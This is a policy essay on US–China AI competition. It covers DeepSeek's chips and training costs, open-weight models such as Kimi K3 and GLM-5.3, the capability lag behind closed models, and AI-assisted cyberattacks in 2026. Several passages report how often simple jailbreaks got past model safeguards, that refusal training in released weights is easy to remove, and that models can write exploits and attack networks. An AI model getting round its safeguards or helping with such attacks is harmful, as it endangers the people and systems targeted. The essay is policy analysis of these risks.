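Accounts of V4's chips differ. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. Both accounts could be true, because different chips can handle different stages of training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words, uses most of the compute. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers, and much of that work resembles ordinary use of the model.

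According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he compared to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that these chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's pre-training. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300 produces about three times as much output as Huawei's newest chip when serving users, but is eight to ten times as fast in frontier training.

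DeepSeek has continued its move to Huawei chips since then. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the software DeepSeek uses to run its newer V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware. According to Li (*DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026), DeepSeek also plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training V5 in 2027. That would test Chinese chips much harder than anything DeepSeek is known to have done with them.

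### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek counted V3's training in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour, and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
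| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The cluster had 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

The number of hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb, which Cunningham also uses, estimates the calculations needed for training by multiplying the parameters active at each step by the amount of training text and then by six. For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in that many hours, each H800 would have had to perform about 340 trillion calculations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at the usual precision.

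Much of the saving came from the design. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, and it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated, which reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow links.

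DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and the test runs it used to choose the design, algorithms and data. Cunningham estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. At that ratio, V3's programme would have used at least $28 million of compute, not counting wages.

The rental price also does not show the cost of owning the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H800, a newcomer would pay about $61 million for 2,048 of them before training began, though it could reuse them.

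During post-training, DeepSeek also gave V3 some of the reasoning ability of its R1 series through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training are very unlikely to include the development of R1.

DeepSeek published the cost of the R1 stage in *Nature* in September 2025. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. A company repeating the work from the beginning would need both stages and would pay about $5.9 million for the final runs alone. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* examines whether DeepSeek developed its models for less than $6 million. DeepSeek almost certainly did not, although the final runs probably cost about that much.

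### Two effects of cheaper training

The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, so even a corrected figure for V3 soon goes out of date. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not close the gap between rich and poor developers. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer invests in computing:

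p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into calculations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts those calculations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

Any improvement lets a developer reach a fixed level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and a private individual, all of whom want some "Capability X". The large investor gets it first. The company and eventually the individual follow as costs fall, but by then the large investor has moved well past X. Dangerous abilities also reach large investors first and individuals last.

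The cost of training a particular image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score every nine months from 2012 to 2022, while AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Combined with the improvement in chips, this cuts the cost of training to a given level of performance by about three-quarters each year.

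Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion, which only the leaders can afford, and that a smaller developer has $10 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 100. At four times a year this takes log 100 ÷ log 4, or about 3.3 years. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| What makes training cheaper | Fall in cost per year | Years to reach a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 1.4 times | 13.3 |
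| Better algorithms only (halving every eight months) | 2.8 times | 4.4 |
| Chips and algorithms together | 4 times | 3.3 |
| A much faster rate, for comparison | 10 times | 2.0 |

The leader benefits too, because after 3.3 years each of its dollars buys 100 times as much effective computing as before. If it has also doubled its spending every year, its budget is ten times larger. The smaller developer can then repeat the original $1 billion run, but the leader can do a run with 1,000 times as much effective computing. The ratio between them has grown from 100 to 1,000, even though the smaller developer has reached the old frontier.

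DeepSeek's own models show both effects. By the rule of thumb above, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations to pre-train, a quarter fewer than V3. Its base version still beats the base version of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most of DeepSeek's tests. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek combined the better methods with about three times V3's compute to aim for higher capability. At V3's cost per calculation, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost roughly $16 million.

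The performance effect keeps the risk of losing control of a new system mostly with the richest developers, whom the two governments can oversee. The access effect adds to the risk of misuse, because more developers can afford any given level of ability each year. If a dangerous level cost $1 billion in late 2026, a developer with $10 million could reach it by about the spring of 2030. Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

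They suggest using that time to prepare defences. For instance, a leader could use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for something a weaker one helped design.

The calculation also assumes that everyone learns about better algorithms at the same time. The leading American companies have largely stopped publishing theirs, which would slow the access effect. DeepSeek speeds it up by publishing papers that describe its methods in enough detail to save other developers a lot of experimentation.

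### Whether a firm elsewhere could follow

DeepSeek initially strengthened the duopoly argument. After R1, there was less reason to doubt that China belonged at the frontier, and Beijing could hold a Chinese laboratory to an agreement. But the argument is weaker if a similar company could appear in a third country.

In a RAND commentary, Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the paper on compute efficiency, explains China's success by comparing chips to production lines. A country with few of them can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or serve a large market. Even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The same reasoning applies to other countries. V3's 2,048 chips amount to about a ten-thousandth of the computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, and many countries have more than that.

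DeepSeek's later behaviour is evidence against such an easy repeat. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) report that Liang funded the company entirely from his personal wealth until the spring of 2026, and that it sought outside money because it was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists computing infrastructure as one of the main uses for the money. That round was about 1,300 times the reported cost of V3's final training run, and DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October.

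Liang told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fortune (2026) adds that he reportedly spoke of a continuing reliance on Nvidia chips. He was raising money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he also put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round, more than any other investor, which suggests he believed the shortage was real.

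A firm elsewhere would need a comparable stock of chips, and money alone may not be enough to get them. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. The Chinese delivery company Meituan reports training LongCat 2.0 entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham finds this technically feasible, but LongCat still performs below the leading models. A developer in Europe or the Gulf would have no domestic chip industry of that size, although it might find American chips easier to buy than a Chinese company does.

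Distillation may also have made DeepSeek's progress look cheaper than it was. A follower sends many questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. The leader has already paid for the research that made those answers good. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had carried out over 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the blog post SolaScript (2026), in *2028*. The total covers Chinese laboratories as a group, so it does not show how much DeepSeek took or how much worse V4 would be without distillation.

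In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, includes the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation among what he considers Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. He mentions a concern that Anthropic's broad language could harm American AI development, and he recalls the company's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. This reply is weak because neither point is about how much ability a model gains from distillation.

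If distillation explains much of DeepSeek's success, a laboratory in Paris or Seoul could copy the method, perhaps with less need for false accounts. It would still need a leading laboratory's model to learn from, and American companies could detect and cut off bulk collection of their models' outputs. Anthropic adds that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Washington would therefore have some control over laboratories that rely on distillation, even in third countries. This supports the non-proliferation claim more than the story of a cheap, independent laboratory would suggest.

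Many of the people who supply this evidence have a stake in how it is interpreted. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it wants Washington to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. It argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, partly because finding them takes many experiments. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it could sell more chips if Washington decided controls were pointless. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI disagree, and note that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

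Chinese claims of self-sufficiency need the same care. The government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model on 1,000 Ascend chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips run models well but struggle with training. But despite their opposed interests, Anthropic and Liang agree on the central point that DeepSeek is short of compute and that the shortage holds it back.

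### What Beijing can see and bind

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 without outside investors, so the Chinese state had no stake through which to influence it. The state has since bought shares. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the June round. Sacra values the company after that round at about 351 billion yuan, which would make the fund's stake roughly 0.3%. The October round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. Liang kept control of the company in the first round.

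Beijing can impose rules on a company without owning shares in it. DeepSeek was a privately funded laboratory when it released R1 with political censorship that followed the state's line, well before the state owned any of the company. Ding mentions the censorship because the American company Perplexity offered a version of R1 without it.

DeepSeek's record on refusing dangerous requests is much weaker. Anthropic cites a US government test in which the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The contrast with censorship suggests that Beijing could have demanded stronger safeguards but had not made them a priority. However, checking whether a model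 gives useful help with a pathogen takes specialists, while a censor can check political answers against a list.

It is also unclear how much Beijing learns about a model before its release. Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to tell the government about flaws found by a model with strong hacking abilities. According to a study Ding quotes, the rules are vague about whom they cover and how serious a flaw must be, and the responsible ministry probably could not handle the volume of reports.

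A rule that required developers to report very large training runs would be clearer, but it could miss DeepSeek. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. By the same rule of thumb, V3 used about a thirtieth of that and V4-Pro about a tenth. If Washington and Beijing agreed to watch only runs above that threshold, they would overlook a laboratory that says it is three to six months behind the frontier. To avoid this, they would have to lower the threshold repeatedly as algorithms improved, or test what models can do regardless of their size.

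Chips may give Beijing its strongest leverage over DeepSeek. Huawei cannot make enough for every Chinese developer, so anyone who can direct its deliveries can influence which laboratories train large models. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei hardware, Washington will lose some of its leverage through Nvidia, and Beijing will gain some. Coverage would stay the same, because it includes developers that either government could bind. But American officials would have fewer ways to influence DeepSeek without Beijing's help.

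## Kimi K3 and models that anyone can download

The Chinese government can influence what a Chinese laboratory does with a model only until the laboratory publishes the weights. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. K3 was close to the frontier in most respects, and from that day anyone in any country with enough chips could run it for any purpose.

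### A large model and a quarrel over its origins

Moonshot had launched K3 as a hosted service eleven days earlier. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The company published a detailed technical report and some of its training software along with the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

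Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than K3 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on another work test, GDPval-AA v2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives these results and notes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, was not a discount product. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $15 per million that it wrote.

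Even so, so many customers signed up that within three days Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, companies with spare chips can host the model themselves, so China's chip shortage, which US export controls make worse, gives Chinese laboratories a practical reason to publish their models' weights.

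K3 was much weaker at hacking than at office work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested it together while it was available only as a hosted service. They gave it 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any code, and K3 turned none into attacks of that kind. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The best American models completed 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, completed 11.

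K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, so the result is weak evidence that K3 could threaten something like a power grid.

In the same week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

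Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. The figures in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Fable 5's release at about 9 June, only 37 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used the answers in the last stages of training, but hardly in the pre-training of a model this large. It could still have trained K3 on answers from older Claude models.

The Trump administration has considered measures against Chinese open models. These measures could stop a cloud company in the United States from hosting K3 for paying customers, but they would have little effect on copies that people run privately abroad.

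Chinese open models are also exempt from the American framework for testing models before release, which gives the government access to top models up to 30 days early. The framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls it a licensing system in practice. Washington therefore has a way to delay a hosted American model, which its developer could withdraw the day after release, but not a Chinese open model, which nobody can withdraw once it has been downloaded. Of the two governments, only Beijing has authority over Moonshot.

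### Why nobody can take a published model back

The developer of a hosted model can watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because people can copy the files, share them, and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

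Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will at first refuse them too. But this safeguard is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

Many attackers would not need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in late August as the successor to GLM-5.2. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but others have also found weak safeguards in Z.ai's models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.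 On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set. CAISI called GLM-5.2's record mixed. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

Stronger refusals would hold back careless or unskilled users but would do little against a competent group with the weights and the time to alter them.

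The size of a model is a more practical obstacle. K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and just holding it in memory takes about 20 H100 chips. Renting those chips would cost about $40 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used in its accounts. Few people have such a machine at home, but many organisations could afford to rent one. A cloud company that rents out the chips might notice what a customer is doing if its government requires it to look.

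This obstacle does not last. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's total, and CAISI found in September that it was the most capable open model at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability, so that the model fails at a task even when it is willing to help. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 launched in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A user cannot restore a missing ability as easily as he can train away a refusal. Someone with enough data, chips and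 skill might still train the model to regain it, so testers would need to know how much effort that takes as well as how the model performs at release.

### How far behind open models are

A capability lag is the time between one group's first model to reach a given ability and another group's first model to match it. For open models, Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. He uses an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index, and has a separate index for hacking, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI and CAISI each use their own tests to compare particular models.

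| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Average of the best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
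| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

K3.1 Pro has two figures because a lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3 was 95 days behind when it came out and 195 days behind when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days later. The claim that open models are "three months behind" can therefore be true one week and out of date soon after, even if both groups keep progressing at the same rate as before.

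K3.1 Pro's ranking also depends on the test. When the model appeared as a hosted service on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another of its indexes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this the first time that a model with open weights, or weights about to be open, had scored so high against frontier models. On the index that Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was 64 days old when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

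Raschka points out that laboratories may also have had private models that reached these scores earlier. If so, a lag that counts only public models understates how far the best downloadable model is behind a laboratory's best system. This hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker cannot use a private model without stealing it. The gap is more important for loss of control, since a model can be dangerous to its own developer before anyone outside knows about it.

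It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI put the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On hacking, AISI found a shorter lag in the summer of 2026 than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range. A cautious estimate is that open models have been two to ten months behind since early 2025, depending on the skill and the month. AISI also warns that its tests cover only hacking and can't support conclusions about other abilities, so there is no comparably good figure for biology.

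### When the ability of Claude Mythos became downloadable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

If a closed model reaches an ability on date *D* and open models lag by *L*, an open model should reach the same ability at about *D + L*. With *D* fixed at 7 April, each of the published lags gives a different date:

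| Lag | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 93 days (general ability, K3.1 Pro in December) | 9 July 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (hacking, AISI) | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months (hacking, Epoch AI) | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months (hacking, AISI's figure for 2025) | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This puts publication at about 28 August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

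"Comparable" is right for writing exploits but doubtful for hacking as a whole. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. But on a broader measure of hacking, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before late August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. If that lag holds, an open model would match Mythos on the broader measure in October or November. Moonshot is the obvious candidate to produce one, but it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

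In June, well before GLM-5.3, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that nobody could any longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. This was premature, though only by about two months. The best open model in June only matched closed models from the previous winter, and K3 still failed at the most serious kind of exploit in July.

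Diplomacy has often moved more slowly than open models. Two years passed between the first official US–China meeting on AI, in May 2024, and Bessent's announcement of new talks in May 2026. At a six-month lag, open models could have caught up with the frontier of the day four times in those two years. DeepSeek released V3, R1 and V4 during that time.

The presidents met more often in 2026. They held summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, then discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The gaps of four months and about two months were short by diplomatic standards, and shorter than most estimates of the lag in hacking. But Moonshot published K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 between the first two meetings, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro before the third. Presidents meeting at this pace could agree on a rule in time to affect the next generation of open models, but they could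 not consider each release individually.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. The agency found no new methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

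Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

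The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is consistent with the calculation above but doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban on open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers who run a model privately leave investigators little evidence of which model they used.

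The British account mentions both resold access and downloads, and the difference matters for the coverage claim. Resold access is a misuse of hosted models, so the developer can still look for such accounts and close them, and its government can require it to try. The two governments could address most of this problem through the companies they regulate if most of the attackers used resold accounts, but very little of it if most used downloads.

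Price probably explains part of the appeal of open models. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four at the task, but an attacker who tries thousands of poorly protected targets may prefer a cheap model even if it usually fails. This would fit the British finding that the attacks were persistent rather than clever.

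All of this is limited evidence of catastrophic risk, because a large number of ordinary breaches is different from a rare event that causes enormous harm. Japan's figures count reports, so they also depend on how many victims notice a breach and report it, and in many of the cases investigators only suspect that AI was used. The FBI's warning is closer to catastrophic risk because it concerns critical infrastructure, but attackers can target a power company without managing to cut off a city's electricity.

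The attacks are evidence against the assumption that criminals would take years to adopt powerful open models, since criminals were using them within months. Defences that are good enough today also depend on how fast organisations install security fixes, and open models have begun to shorten the time available. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

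The autumn's attacks are a poor guide to how quickly open models would lead to harm in biology. Defences are harder to prepare there, as Pilz and colleagues point out, but making and spreading a pathogen takes laboratory work that a downloaded model cannot do by itself.

### Acting before release

The most important open models in this account all came from firms that Washington or Beijing could have stopped before publication. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Amazon is American. Defenders of a bilateral channel can therefore accept everything above about published weights and still argue that two governments are enough if they act before the weights are published. In the invented example of the coverage sum, acting before publication raises the governments' reach over downloaded models from 0.1 to 0.9.

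Raschka's figures for 3 December give a rough idea of what each government could achieve alone. If Beijing had blocked every Chinese model stronger than Amazon's Ergo, the best open model would have been Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier instead of K3.1 Pro's 93. A Chinese check alone would therefore have widened the gap by 84 days, while an American one would have made no difference because K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Ergo. With both checks in force, the gap would have kept growing until a laboratory in a third country, such as Mistral, published a better open model.

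Even an 84-day lag can be useful. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Mythos Preview's users found their 10,000 flaws in such a period. A check that only delays publication would therefore still reduce the risk from hacking.

Governments could already act in the short interval between a model's launch as a hosted service and the release of its weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3 eleven days after launch and those of K3.1 Pro after twelve. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. In that time outsiders can test the model, and its developer can still reconsider releasing the weights. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before the weights came out.

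That assessment also shows how little testers can do in a week. AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 restricted which tests they could run, and their overall score for its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. The timing was worse for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's assessment to 17 September, almost three weeks after the model's release. The testers had no power to stop the publication of either model. A serious check would need earlier access (perhaps the 30 days in the American framework), an agreed limit on what a model may do, and a government willing to enforce that limit.

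Chinese companies have taken some precautions on their own. Z.ai used its two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's capabilities. These efforts to limit what reaches the public suggest that the companies see the danger and can accept a short delay. But each company chose its own standard, and both eventually released their models. Even after Z.ai's precautions, Anthropic could get GLM-5.3 to misbehave in most of its attempts.

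OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by making organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. A company that sells access can do this more easily than one that gives its model away. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about highly capable open models. OpenAI competes with such models, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to restrict open weights was meant to protect American sales.

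A rule that applied equally to both countries would also burden China more. American laboratories have the chips to serve customers from their own data centres, and the largest ones already keep their best models closed. Moonshot had to turn subscribers away within days, and publishing weights is its main way of getting K3 to users it lacks the chips to serve. Beijing might therefore want something in return for accepting the rule, most obviously more chips. Washington would then have to give up some of its lead in computing power to gain a check on releases.

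Chinese officials also take some pride in open models. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Xi's remarks on AI that July covered both openness and control. Most models are not dangerous, so these aims conflict only for the few that would fail a safety test. An agreement would have to specify which aim takes priority for those models.

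Loke and Casper propose shared standards for open models and note that anyone can inspect published weights. This would make the standards easier to verify than most arms control agreements. American officials could download a Chinese model and test it instead of trusting a Chinese statement about its abilities or sending inspectors to Beijing, and Chinese officials could do the same with Ergo. They would probably discover a violation within weeks.

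Inspecting a model after its weights are published comes too late to stop that model from breaking the rule. Inspection can deter violations, depending on how the other country would respond and whether the company expects to publish again. It is also better at finding an ability than at proving that none exists, since a model that lacks an ability when tested may gain it with further training. Shared standards would therefore work best combined with a test before release. The other country could then use the public weights to confirm that the test was honest.

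MacCarthy and Schonander would have the two governments discuss the security of open models but would not press China to restrict their release. There is a good case for this. Users can run open models at low cost, without sending data to the developer or risking that a provider will change or withdraw them. AISI acknowledges these benefits and uses open weights in some of its own safety research. GLM-5.3 is available to defenders as well as attackers. Demanding that China give up these benefits could also end the talks before they produced anything else.

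If the governments followed this advice, though, a bilateral channel would still give them little control over downloaded models. They could warn each other about new abilities and help organisations prepare, which would reduce the harm from misuse but not control who can commit it. A narrower demand might avoid many of the drawbacks. The two governments could leave most open models alone and require tests only for those near a dangerous level of ability in hacking or biology. Developers could then remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model, as Moonshot chose to do with K3.1 Pro.

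## American chips in the Gulf

Checks on releases in the United States and China would not bind a laboratory in a third country. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan some of the largest AI data centres outside the two powers and intend to fill them mainly with American chips. Whether these sites extend Washington's reach or become places where neither government has much say depends on who could stop a training run there.

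### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Builders measure AI data centres by how much power they can supply to their chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

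Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

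Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced a first delivery of Nvidia chips in May 2026 and said more were on the way (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*). But on 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected before the end of the year.

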